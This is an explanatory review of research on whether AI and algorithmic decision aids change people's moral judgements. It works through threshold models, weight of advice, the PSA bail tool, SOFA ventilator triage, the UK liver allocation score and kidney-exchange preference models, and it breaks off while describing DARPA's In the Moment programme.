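# Whether AI advice changes people's own moral judgements in triage, bail and allocation decisions

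## What counts as a change in moral judgement in triage, bail and allocation

Decision support systems are computer systems that give a person information or advice about a case but leave the final decision to that person. American courts use them when deciding who waits for trial in jail, and hospitals and public agencies use or consider them for allocating scarce treatment, housing and money. Some systems supply only a prediction, such as a 30% chance that a defendant will miss a court date. Others supply a recommendation about what to do, which already reflects a view of which errors matter more. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can also supply a moral argument in ordinary prose.

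The usual argument for decision support is that it gives people better facts. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, describe the assumption behind this argument, which is that a risk score improves an official's predictions without changing how the official weighs risk against other considerations. If that assumption is wrong, advice also changes moral judgement, meaning a person's view of what is right in a case, including how much each consideration should count. This is hard to check because court files and hospital records don't directly record moral judgements.

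### Three decisions that facts do not settle

Triage means sorting patients when there is too little treatment for everyone. A hospital might have one available ventilator and two patients who need it. The first has a 60% chance of surviving with the machine and the second 40%, and each has a 10% chance without it. A doctor who wants to save the most lives always gives it to the first patient. A colleague who thinks both patients have an equal claim tosses a coin. Over a hundred such pairs, the first policy leaves 70 people alive on average and the coin toss leaves 60, but the coin toss raises the weaker patient's chance of survival from 10% to 25%. The doctors can agree on all these figures and still disagree about how to decide who gets the ventilator.

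In a bail decision, an American court chooses whether an unconvicted defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. Constitutional doctrine permits detention when the government's interest in safety "outweighs" the individual's interest in liberty, but Stevenson and Mayson point out in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* that it does not specify how to balance the two. Their example is a court that could prevent one armed robbery by jailing ten people for thirty days each, without knowing which of the ten would commit it. A better forecast might reduce the ten to five, but someone would still have to judge whether five is too many. When Stevenson and Mayson asked survey respondents to compare time in jail with being the victim of a crime, the median respondent thought one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery and a month as bad as an aggravated assault.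 On that scale, the ten detentions would do as much harm as ten aggravated assaults to prevent one robbery.

Allocation decisions involve weighing need against expected benefit. In *Just Resource Allocation?*, Kube, Das and colleagues (2022) studied such a decision in homeless services in St. Louis, where an agency has a few places in transitional housing (a stable home with support services for an extended period) and can offer everyone else only a short stay in an emergency shelter. They used past records to predict each household's chance of asking for homeless services again within two years. For example, one household might have a 70% chance of returning after a shelter stay and 60% after transitional housing, while another has a 40% chance after a shelter stay and 15% after transitional housing. The first household is worse off in either case, but the second would benefit more from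 transitional housing. Kube and colleagues call people who favour the first kind of household vulnerability-oriented and people who favour the second outcome-oriented. When they gave members of the public such choices with the probabilities stated, most people consistently favoured one kind of household.

### Four things that advice can change

The most obvious effect of advice is to change a factual estimate. For example, a judge might think a defendant has a 35% chance of misconduct, then see a risk score and raise the estimate to 45%. Risk scores are meant to do this, and if the score is accurate, the judge is better informed.

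Advice may also alter a value weight, which is how much one consideration, such as safety or liberty, counts relative to the others. The judge believes the same things about the defendant as before but gives more weight to avoiding misconduct. Showing a risk figure without a matching figure for the harm of jail might well have that effect. Green and Chen argue that a systematic change of this kind amounts to a change in public policy, since the law leaves the balance to the officials who apply it, and that it would come about without debate.

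A decision can also change without any change in moral judgement. A judge who still thinks release is right may detain a defendant because departing from the score requires an explanation, or invites blame if the defendant offends. This is compliance, which is easy to mistake for persuasion. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, participants answered a question after hearing a group agree on a wrong answer. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) adapted this design to moral dilemmas, showing 165 participants verdicts that conflicted with accepted moral norms. An AI that explained its choices influenced their answers about as much as a human majority did. Participants who repeated the AI's verdict may have been persuaded by it, or may only have been complying.

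The remaining possibility is that a person's judgement stays changed after the advice is gone. A change in their estimates, or in the weight they give to different considerations, can fade by the next morning or last for years. Compliance should end when the advice does, though a person who complies often enough may come to believe in what they do. Lasting change matters most in practice because it also affects decisions made without advice, as when a judge applies the new weights in hearings where there is no risk score.

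### The threshold model

A small piece of decision theory makes the difference between estimates and value weights exact. Call the judge's estimate of the risk of misconduct p, the harm of misconduct M and the harm of detention D. Releasing the defendant has an expected harm of p × M. Detaining has a harm of D, whatever the defendant would have done. The judge therefore detains when

p × M > D, which is the same as p > D / M.

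The judge's decision threshold is the estimated risk at which they switch from release to detention. It equals D / M, the harm of detention divided by the harm of misconduct. If D is 4 and M is 10, the threshold is 0.40. The judge releases a defendant whose estimated risk is 0.35, because the expected harm of release is 3.5 and the harm of detention is 4.

Suppose the judge then sees a risk score. If it raises their estimate to 0.45, the expected harm of release becomes 4.5 and the judge detains the defendant without any change in values. But if the estimate stays at 0.35 and the score, by drawing attention to danger, raises how harmful misconduct feels to the judge from 10 to 12.5, the threshold drops to 4 / 12.5 = 0.32 and the judge detains the same defendant.

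| | Estimated risk | Harm of misconduct | Harm of detention | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the score | 0.35 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | release |
| The estimate changes | 0.45 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | detain |
| A value weight changes | 0.35 | 12.5 | 4 | 0.32 | detain |
| The judge merely complies | 0.35 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | detain |

A study that records only decisions has only the last column. Even if a researcher could observe the threshold, it would not show which of the two harms had changed. The threshold would also have been 0.32 if the judge had come to care less about jail, so that the harm of detention fell from 4 to 3.2, because the two harms affect choices only through their ratio.

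This model is standard. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) states the bail problem in the same way and measures the cost of detention in units of crime prevented, which would be 0.4 in the example. Pauker and Kassirer developed an older version for medicine, which *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out and extends. Under it, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. The formula also applies to bail, with detention as the treatment. Detaining a person who would have offended prevents a harm of 10 and causes a harm of 4, so B is 6. Detaining a person who would not have offended only causes the harm of 4, so H is 4. The threshold is 1 / (1 + 6/4), which is again 0.40.

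Djulbegovic and colleagues also added a term for the patient's values, which multiplies the harms of treatment. Blood thinners, for example, prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. Suppose one halves a 20% risk of grave complications in people who have the clotting disease, and causes comparably serious bleeding in 2% of everyone who takes it. A patient who minds the two harms equally should accept the drug once the probability of disease passes 0.02 / (0.5 × 0.20) = 0.20. A patient who minds bleeding twice as much as the complications has a threshold of 0.40. If the probability is 0.30, the first patient should accept the drug and the second should decline it, and neither is making a mistake even though the evidence is the same.

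So nobody can set a threshold from data alone. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) says that "decision thresholds are value-laden" because a threshold reflects how the decision-maker values four possible results: jailing someone who would have offended, jailing someone who would not have, releasing someone who offends, and releasing someone who does not. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) similarly interpret strict judges as accepting more needless detentions in order to have fewer releases that end in crime, and lenient judges as doing the reverse.

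The survey of jail and crime shows how much the threshold for detention can depend on the weights given to each harm. If a month in jail is as bad as an aggravated assault, jailing someone for a month to prevent such an assault is justified only if the assault is otherwise certain, a threshold of 1.00. Stevenson and Mayson report that, under one widely used risk tool, defendants in the highest risk group had a 2.5% chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to hold forty of them for a month to avert one such offence. A judge who detains at that level of risk either treats the offence as at least forty times as bad as the month in jail or estimates the risk to be much higher than the tool supports. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that courts tacitly discount the welfare of the people they detain.

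Some moral views do not fit in the model. People who hold that the state may never lock up a responsible adult only to prevent a future crime have no threshold, and if advice led them to adopt one, that would be a larger change than any shift in a ratio. The simple version of the model also assumes that detention does the same harm to every defendant, whether or not they have a job to lose or children at home. And people may not separate facts from values as cleanly as the model does. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that judges' ideology can distort how they evaluate evidence, so a judge who comes to care more about crime may also start to see more risk. Still, without some way of separating the two, we could tell that more defendants went to jail after judges saw a score, but not whether the score had changed the judges' estimates of risk or their values.

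The same ambiguity appears in research unrelated to AI. *Discrimination Against Immigrants in the Criminal Justice System* (2022) models each judge as having a predicted risk, which may be biased, and a personal release threshold. A judge who overrates every immigrant's risk by 0.05 will detain exactly the same people as one who predicts correctly but holds immigrants to a threshold 0.05 lower. A good risk score could correct the first judge's predictions, but the second judge's predictions are already correct.

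### How far a person moves: weight of advice

Psychologists have a standard measure of how much people use advice. In the usual experiment a participant makes an estimate, hears an adviser's estimate and may then revise. The measure is

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

In an example from Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), someone starts at 150, receives advice of 163 and settles on 155. The person has moved 5 of a possible 13, so the weight is 5 / 13, or 0.38. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. If the judge who went from 0.35 to 0.45 had seen a score of 0.55, the weight would be 0.10 / 0.20, or 0.5.

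An average of this measure can hide differences in how people respond to advice. Himmelstein and Budescu give 0.2 to 0.3 as a common range for the mean, which suggests that people trust themselves more than their advisers. But the same researchers also model declining the advice, adopting it and compromising as three separate responses. If five people out of ten ignore a score and five copy it, the mean weight is 0.5 even though nobody compromised. The five who copied the score matter most to concerns about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough.

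Weight of advice also misses some kinds of influence. Advice that gets zero weight can still raise a person's confidence, according to *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, and a more confident judge may be less willing to hear the defence out. More seriously for moral questions, the judge in the third row of the table kept the same estimate, 0.35, but came to feel that misconduct was more harmful. That judge's weight of advice would be zero, even though the advice changed the decision.

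Researchers can apply the formula directly to moral ratings. Someone who rates an action's acceptability as 3 out of 7, sees a chatbot's rating of 6 and moves to 4 has given the chatbot's rating a weight of one third. The formula measures only how far the person moved, not why. They may have found the argument good, wanted to seem agreeable, or deferred, which means adopting a view because the adviser holds it. The formula also doesn't work when the answer is a choice between two patients, because there is no distance to measure.

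### What each study design can show

To measure weight of advice, researchers record a person's answer before and after the advice. This shows how much each person's answer changed, but answers also change without advice. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked over 400 members of the public to choose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Six pairs of patients appeared in each of three to five sessions, with the patients and their details reshuffled to keep people from remembering them. Participants received no advice, yet on average they changed their answer to the same pair about 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the trade-offs were harder. So if 15% of doctors choose a different patient after seeing an AI's choice, the advice may have had no effect.

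Some of that drift was not random, because some participants relied increasingly on the one factor that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues think the cause could be tiredness or people working out what they believe, and the choices alone are not enough to tell which.

Researchers can account for answers that would have changed anyway by including a group that gets no advice. Suppose they assign doctors at random, and 18% of those with advice change their answer, compared with 12% of those without. Apart from chance, the six-point gap is the effect of the advice. Counting only switches towards the advice helps, since random changes should go both ways. But the comparison can't show whether the advice changed people's moral priorities or their beliefs about the facts. Green and Chen make this complaint about an earlier experiment in which 340 judges passed simulated sentences. A risk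 assessment made the judges more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a well-off one. They may have given more weight to risk, or given it the same weight but changed their beliefs about who was risky.

To separate the two, researchers need to know what people believed about the risk. But asking participants to estimate the risk makes them think about it, which is an effect the score itself might have. In their experiment on bail and loans, Green and Chen therefore took estimates from one set of participants and decisions from another. Because the estimates are group averages, the method can detect a shift in how people in general turn risk into decisions but cannot trace any single person's reasoning.

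Another way is to state the facts, so that participants have little left to estimate. In one task, Kube and colleagues asked participants to choose between households and showed them only outcome predictions. People who had seen outcome predictions earlier in the study were more likely to choose by benefit. Kube and colleagues estimate that earlier exposure changed people from vulnerability-oriented to outcome-oriented about one-third of the time. Since everyone in that task chose from predictions, the effect is unlikely to come from different beliefs about the households and is better explained by a change in priorities.

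Researchers can estimate a person's value weights from enough choices on stated facts. Keswani and colleagues describe a model in which the log odds of choosing patient A over patient B are the sum, across features, of each feature's weight times the difference between the patients. Suppose a person's weights are 0.5 for each dependent child and 0.10 for each year of life gained. Patient A has two more children, and patient B would gain eight more years. The sum is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, which gives a 55% chance of choosing A. If advice raises the weight on a year of life to 0.15, the sum becomes 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the chance of choosing A falls to 45%. Estimating weights this way comes close to observing a change in a value weight. But the models that Keswani and colleagues fitted to each session agreed less with one another as time passed, even with no adviser involved, so this design needs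 a group without advice, as the simpler ones do.

None of this separates conviction from compliance, which requires testing people again without the advice. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), for instance, followed participants up two weeks after their conversations. If answers revert, the first change was compliance or a passing influence. If they hold, people may have changed their minds, or may remember their earlier answers and want to be consistent. New cases are therefore a better test than old ones. A revised estimate about one defendant should not affect the judgement of another, while a revised weight on safety should show up in every case the judge hears. But a judge who has seen several hundred scores may also have learned something true about which defendants miss court, and would apply that to new cases too. Retests therefore also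 need to measure estimates separately.

Few studies can do all of this at once, and those in the most realistic settings can usually do the least. As Green and Chen note, officials' own perceptions of risk are not recorded in ordinary practice. Research in real courts involves professional judges, real defendants and real consequences, but it generally has to rely on the decisions alone. Studies that can distinguish a changed estimate from a changed value have so far relied heavily on members of the public judging hypothetical people.

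## Scoring tools and the value choices inside them

To tell whether advice has changed someone's values, we need to know which values the advice already contained. Whoever builds a scoring tool has to decide what it will predict, over what period, and which scores count as low or high. The judge or doctor who uses the tool mostly sees the result, which looks like a measurement.

Most of these tools are simpler than the talk of AI suggests. A typical bail tool is a short list of questions with points for each answer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that most risk tools in criminal justice use older statistical methods rather than machine learning, in which a computer finds the predictive patterns itself. They found only one advanced machine-learning tool in real use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

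### How the Public Safety Assessment scores a defendant

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a point system of this kind, developed in 2013 by the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, an American charity. Its developers used data on about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions, according to *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025). *Implementing the PSA*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which helps courts use the tool, lists Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah as statewide users, along with many counties elsewhere, three of which adopted it in 2026. Other places have their own point systems. New York City's uses eight factors, and *Updating the Data* (2026), from the city's Criminal Justice Agency (CJA), announces new court-appearance rates for them. Multnomah County, in Oregon, names further tools from Virginia, Ohio and the federal courts.

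The PSA uses nine factors to predict three outcomes: missing a court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending, one earlier conviction for a misdemeanour (a lesser crime) and one missed court date eight months ago. The official tables in APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give him these points. A dash means the factor does not count towards that outcome.

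| Factor | His record | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 22 | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | no | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier violent convictions | none | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court dates, past two years | one | 2 | 1 | – |
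| Missed court dates, older | none | 0 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | none | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| **Result** | | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | no flag |

Fixed bands turn the points into results. Three or four points for missed court dates give a score of 4, and seven or eight points for new arrests give a score of 5. The violence flag appears at four points. Under APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022), courts must report the three results separately and calculate them by computer to avoid mistakes.

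The designers chose to predict arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as on what people do. Under APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), a new arrest for any offence that could carry a jail sentence counts as a failure. A second shoplifting arrest therefore counts as much as an arrest for armed robbery, except that the robbery also counts towards the violence outcome. The prediction covers the time until the case ends, so a defendant in a slow court has longer to fail.

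Under the manual, staff must count our defendant's missed court date even if he says he was in hospital that day, although they can tell the judge what he said. They must also count it if there is no record that he ever received the summons. Without that one missed date, his scores would be 3 and 4 instead of 4 and 5.

Small differences near a cut-off can matter as much. Defendants get two points for youth only if they are under 23, and the manual uses age at arrest, not at the time of the alleged offence. If police had taken a few weeks longer to find him and he had turned 23, his new-arrest score would have been 4. If the charge had been a punch in a bar instead of shoplifting, he would have had four points for violence and a flag. A higher cut-off for the flag would miss more of the people who go on to commit violence but wrongly flag fewer of those who do not, so where to set it depends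 on which error is worse.

The designers also left out race and sex, and staff may not use juvenile records or anything the defendant says in an interview. Orleans Parish Criminal District Court's *Public Safety Assessment Bench Card* (2024) reminds judges that the PSA does not predict lethality in domestic violence cases. The PSA's nine factors inform a judge about the risk of misconduct, but none concerns the harm that detention would do to the defendant.

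### One defendant, four recommendations

Each jurisdiction turns PSA scores into recommendations using a table, usually called a matrix, that matches the scores to conditions of release. Prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and judges normally help design the matrix. The judge receives a printout or computer file, which *Triage Score* (2026) describes as showing the scores, the nine inputs, the past events behind them and the recommendation.

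Our defendant's scores lead to quite different advice under four of these tables. Two are grids, one from Tuolumne County, California (2024), and the other from the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *PSA Decision Making Framework* (2015), for Arizona, adds the two scores together. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) describes an early matrix from Dane County, Wisconsin, which the county has since changed. It recommends cash bail if either score is 5 or more.

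| Place | At 22 (scores 4 and 5) | At 23 (scores 4 and 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuolumne County | release with monthly check-ins | release without check-ins |
| New Orleans | release with two meetings and two calls a month | the same |
| Arizona, 2015 | if released, maximum conditions | release with the third level of conditions |
| Dane County, early matrix | cash bail | release on a signature, with no money up front |

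His scores are identical in each place, so the differences come from local choices about how much risk justifies how much restriction, and partly from how much supervision each place can provide. Arizona's addition also gave equal weight to one step up the scale for missing court and one step up the scale for a new arrest. A judge who thinks a missed hearing is a nuisance and a new crime is a serious harm would reject that weighting, but might not notice it in a single recommendation.

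Recommending cash bail is a documented case of a design choice that hurt a group. Two defendants with the same scores get the same recommendation, but only the one who can pay is released. In *Responsible Use of the PSA*, APPR and the foundation's successor, Arnold Ventures, accept that money conditions disproportionately keep poor people and people of colour in jail, and add that the evidence shows no improvement in court appearance or public safety. In response, they withdrew the early kind of matrix. Since 2018 they have told courts to use one that applies only after a judge has decided on release and that includes no recommendations of detention or cash bail. They also advise against red and orange boxes, which can "needlessly raise concerns among decision makers", so they thought a box's colour might affect a judge even if the score in it was the same.

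APPR also objects to "bump-ups", which automatically raise the recommended level because of the charge, arguing that they can undermine the research behind the scores. Arizona's 2015 framework applied them to charges including kidnapping and domestic violence. But APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* concedes that someone with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low, and that many jurisdictions therefore add guidance for such cases. A serious charge may do little to predict whether a new offence will occur, yet still suggest that one would be very harmful. Whether that potential harm should affect the recommendation is a value judgement.

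### How accurate pretrial scores are

Researchers usually report the accuracy of these tools as an AUC, or "area under the curve". The Connecticut Sentencing Commission's *Connecticut Pretrial Tool Assessment Report* (2019) explains this as the probability that a randomly chosen defendant who failed, for example by missing court, had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who succeeded. Coin tosses would give 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, found values from 0.64 to 0.73. The tools are clearly better than chance, but they still rank about three pairs in ten in the wrong order.

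In New Mexico, Severson and colleagues analysed 10,872 cases involving felonies, the more serious crimes. The score for missing court separates defendants well, as 90% of those with the lowest score came to their hearings, but so did 48.5% of those with the highest. The violence flag did less well, with an AUC of 0.57 in an earlier evaluation in the state's Bernalillo County.

The same score can also mean different things in different places. In Tuolumne County's matrix, 47% of people with the highest new-arrest score are listed as staying free of arrest, a figure taken from the places where the PSA was developed. In New Mexico, about 60% of people with that score stayed free of arrest. Printing success rates is also a choice, since the matrix could have listed the 53% arrest rate instead.

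An AUC also doesn't measure how often a warning is right, which depends on how common the outcome is. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, works this out for violent crime. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 released defendants will go on to a violent arrest. A tool flags 12 of those 30, or 40%, and 97 of the other 970, or 10%. It is then right about 12 of the 109 people it flags, or 11%. The 40% and 10% rates are close to those Pollanen calculates for COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. A court would have to detain about nine flagged people to prevent one violent offence, which the label "high risk" does not make clear.

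A tool's errors can also affect some groups more than others. Using data from Broward County, Florida, Pollanen finds that COMPAS wrongly flagged 14.2% of Black defendants who did not go on to commit violence, compared with 4.9% of white defendants who did not. The Black defendants had more recorded risk factors on average. Heavier policing could produce that pattern by giving people longer records without making them more dangerous, though Pollanen does not claim to have shown that this happened in Broward County.

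### Rationing ventilators by organ failure

Crisis standards of care are rules that American states and hospitals prepare for emergencies in which they cannot treat everyone as usual. Many of them use the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) to rank patients for ventilators. Intensive care doctors created SOFA in the 1990s to describe how ill a patient was, not to ration treatment, and they still use it every day for its original purpose.

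To calculate a Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, a doctor gives 0 to 4 points for each of six systems: lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. Totals range from 0 to 24, and a higher total means a higher risk of death. Douglas White and Bernard Lo proposed an influential way to turn this total into a priority score in their 2020 article *A Framework for Rationing Ventilators and Critical Care Beds During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. A SOFA total below 6 gives 1 priority point, 6 to 8 gives 2, 9 to 11 gives 3, and 12 or more gives 4. Patients with serious long-term illnesses receive extra priority points. The triage team offers ventilators first to the patients with the fewest priority points.

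This rule rests on the moral position that scarce ventilators should go to the people most likely to survive. SOFA indicates how likely a patient is to die, but a doctor who wants to save the most lives needs to know how much a ventilator would improve the patient's chance of survival. Someone with a low score might have survived without one. The bands add a further judgement by treating totals of 6 and 8 as equal but 8 and 9 as different.

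The rule uses age only to break ties, although age can be the better predictor. In 2021 Robert Raschke and colleagues studied 675 patients on ventilators with COVID-19 pneumonia and found an AUC of 0.59 for SOFA and 0.66 for age alone. A designer who wanted only accuracy would have ranked these patients by age. Most people would see that as a moral decision about old people rather than a technical improvement, but leaving age out is also a moral decision about them.

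The kidney points look neutral but can disadvantage Black Americans, who are more likely to have chronic kidney disease. Doctors score the kidneys partly by creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly. Suppose two patients each have 4 points from their lungs and circulation. One has healthy kidneys and a total of 4. The other has had kidney failure for years, controlled by dialysis, and gets 4 more points for a total of 8. The second patient ranks behind the first, although the extra points reflect an old condition and not the present emergency.

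Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues tested for this in the 2021 paper *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises*, using records of about 113,000 patients at 27 hospitals. SOFA overestimated the death rate of Black patients and underestimated that of white patients. A simulation of crisis rules wrongly excluded 9.4% of Black patients from the highest priority group. Removing creatinine from the score reduced the error.

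White and Lo answered wider criticism of this kind in *Mitigating Inequities and Saving Lives with ICU Triage during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, also from 2021. They kept the chance of survival as a criterion, but rejected longer-term life expectancy and proposed correcting patients' scores to offset existing inequalities. This deliberately departs from the best estimate of who will survive. Whether it is right depends on how much weight to give fairness between groups relative to the number of lives saved.

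### The UK's liver score

Severe illness counts against a patient in ventilator triage but in the patient's favour in the UK's system for allocating donated livers. That system began in 2018 and matches livers from dead donors to adults nationwide (NHS Blood and Transplant, *National Liver Offering Scheme*). According to the agency's guide for patients, *The new National Liver Offering Scheme* (2018), people who would die within days without a transplant always come first, and other patients are ranked by their Transplant Benefit Score.

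The score is the number of days a patient is predicted to live over the next five years with this particular liver, minus the number predicted without a transplant. The liver is offered first to the patient with the highest score. The transplant centre sees an offer for a named patient, which its doctors can accept or decline. Using benefit was an open and deliberate choice. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National liver offering roadshow presentation*, a conference of specialists considered several possible schemes and concluded that one based on benefit was the most appropriate.

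The effect of the five-year limit is harder to see. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 2.4 years without a transplant and 25 years with one, and a 65-year-old would live 0.7 years without and 12 years with. Over a lifetime the younger patient would gain 22.6 years and the older one 11.3. But if only the first five years count, the younger patient gains 2.6 years and the older one 4.3, so the older patient gets the liver.

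Real patients show the same pattern. At the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh, patients aged 60 or over and those aged 25 to 49 were equally ill by the usual measure of liver disease, but the score gave the older group a median benefit of 1,317 days and the younger group 706. Predicted survival after a transplant was almost the same, at 1,599 days for the older group and 1,573 for the younger. Nearly all of the difference came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for the older patients and 861 for the younger. The score counts survival only up to five years, or 1,826 days, so a patient with a predicted survival of 861 days without a transplant can gain at most 965, however long a new liver might last. The American and continental European systems tested on the same patients did not favour either age group.

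The limit has some arguments in its favour. Forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they go, and someone who will die this year has a claim that does not depend on how many decades another patient might gain. The scheme also officially aimed both to gain more years of life from each liver and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. These aims can conflict, and a short horizon favours the second.

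*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* defends the scheme on the grounds that deaths on the waiting list fell in its first two years and survival after transplant did not get worse. It adds that the scheme's evaluators investigate signs that it may disadvantage some patients. Death rates on the list also became more equal across age groups, as livers went to older patients who would previously have gone without. But fewer deaths overall cannot show that younger patients are waiting a fair length of time, especially if they become much sicker before they receive an offer.

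NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, according to its *NLOS 90 month monitoring report*. The scheme was still running when the agency began a wider review of whether to keep or change it. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a group of patient charities welcomed the review and asked for independent experts to check the calculation and for the agency to share it openly with patients.

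## Systems that learn or state moral preferences

Specialists and officials chose the values in the liver score and the bail matrices. Researchers have also built systems whose values come from the public or from the particular medic who will use them. General language models have no explicit weights for triage or transplants, so researchers give them cases and infer the models' priorities from their choices.

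### Kidney priorities from public choices

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors so that each can receive a compatible kidney. An algorithm looks for the combination of swaps that gives the most transplants, and sometimes several combinations tie. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tested whether the public's moral judgements could break these ties. Their study was a proof of concept, and they do not recommend using its results in a real exchange.

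The researchers began by asking 100 people online which facts about a patient ought to count and which ought not. People most often wanted age to count, followed by behaviour that affects health, such as drinking, and then general health. Only 18 answers listed dependents, such as young children, as something that ought to count, and the researchers left that feature out. Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking and whether they had skin cancer in remission. Each feature had two options, which made eight kinds of patient, and every participant judged all 28 pairs.

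Freedman and colleagues turned the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players from the results of their matches:

P(i is chosen over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the score of patient i. A computer finds the eight scores that best fit all the choices. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the top patient gets a score of 1.

| Age | Alcoholic drinks before diagnosis | Skin cancer in remission | Score |
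|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | no | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | yes | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | no | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | no | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | yes | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | yes | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 a day | no | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | yes | 0.003 |

When neither patient has cancer, the model predicts that 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070), or about 60%, of people would give the kidney to the 30-year-old who drank heavily rather than the 70-year-old who rarely drank.

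The scores show how reliably people prefer one patient to another, not how strongly. If everyone thought one patient was only slightly more deserving, everyone would choose that patient and the gap in scores would be huge. Freedman and colleagues therefore don't let the scores decide how many people get a kidney. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the combination with the highest total score among those that reach this number.

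Breaking ties this way still has a large effect. When someone can swap with either the 30-year-old heavy drinker or the 70-year-old light drinker, but not both, the algorithm always picks the younger patient, although the model predicts that 40% of the public would have picked the older one. In simulations of five years of matching, the original and new algorithms each found a kidney for about 62% of patients, but the new one matched patients in the top-ranked group nearly twice as often as those in the bottom-ranked group. Almost all of this difference was among patients whose blood type already made them hard to match.

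Freedman and colleagues also replaced the scores with nearly equal ones, from 1 down to 0.993, and kept the same order. The results barely changed, so a narrow public preference can affect patients about as much as an overwhelming one if both rank patients in the same order.

### What people say about how they choose

A model like this assumes that people have fairly stable preferences. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) examined that assumption by interviewing 20 members of the American public. The interviewees chose between two kidney patients at a time and explained their reasons as they went.

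Their methods varied widely. One person thought it mattered whether a patient had dependents but not whether there were one or two, because losing a parent is an enormous harm in either case. Another compared the years of life each patient would gain and considered dependents only if those were close. Several counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Ten of the 20 used thresholds like these or otherwise gave a feature more weight at some levels than at others.

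Many models of moral preference are linear, like the earlier one with fixed weights for children and years of life gained. Suppose someone gives a patient 1 point for having any children and nothing for further children. A linear model might assign half a point per child. It would then understate the difference between having no children and having one, and would score a patient with three children above a patient with one, though the person scores them equally. More flexible models can represent such rules, but Keswani and colleagues think covering every moral situation may take an unmanageable number of rules, and each person would need their own set.

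Participants were also still working out what they thought, a problem that better statistics would not solve. Four of the 20 changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature mattered. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant should be irrelevant, then began using them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six lacked confidence in their decisions, and some said more information might change them.

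When people change their answers during an interview, it is harder to tell how advice from a system trained on those answers affects their judgement. If the system were trained on the opening answers, its advice would favour a view the person had since given up. If it were trained on the later answers, its advice would reflect whatever the interview had prompted the person to think about. In either case, a person who moved towards the advice might be returning to a considered view or abandoning one.

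Most of the interviewees wanted a human to supervise any AI used for this purpose, but one looked forward to following the computer's answer so as not to "feel regret or guilt about it". Such deference might be more likely with a system trained on the public's values than with a risk score alone, because the system's answers are presented as what people think is right. Experiments at Duke University have since examined how people respond to AI feedback on kidney allocation choices.

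### Triage systems matched to one medic

Averaging the public's choices hides the minority who disagree. DARPA, the American military's research agency, runs a programme called In the Moment that instead tries to match a system to a single decision-maker. According to DARPA's *In the Moment*, there has been no way to quantify how individuals make decisions, and so no way to align a machine with them. The programme began with battlefield triage.

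McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, describe four attributes that the programme measured:

- Merit focus is how far a medic gives priority to patients according to their moral responsibility for what happened.
- Affiliation focus is how far a medic favours patients with closer ties to the medic's own unit.
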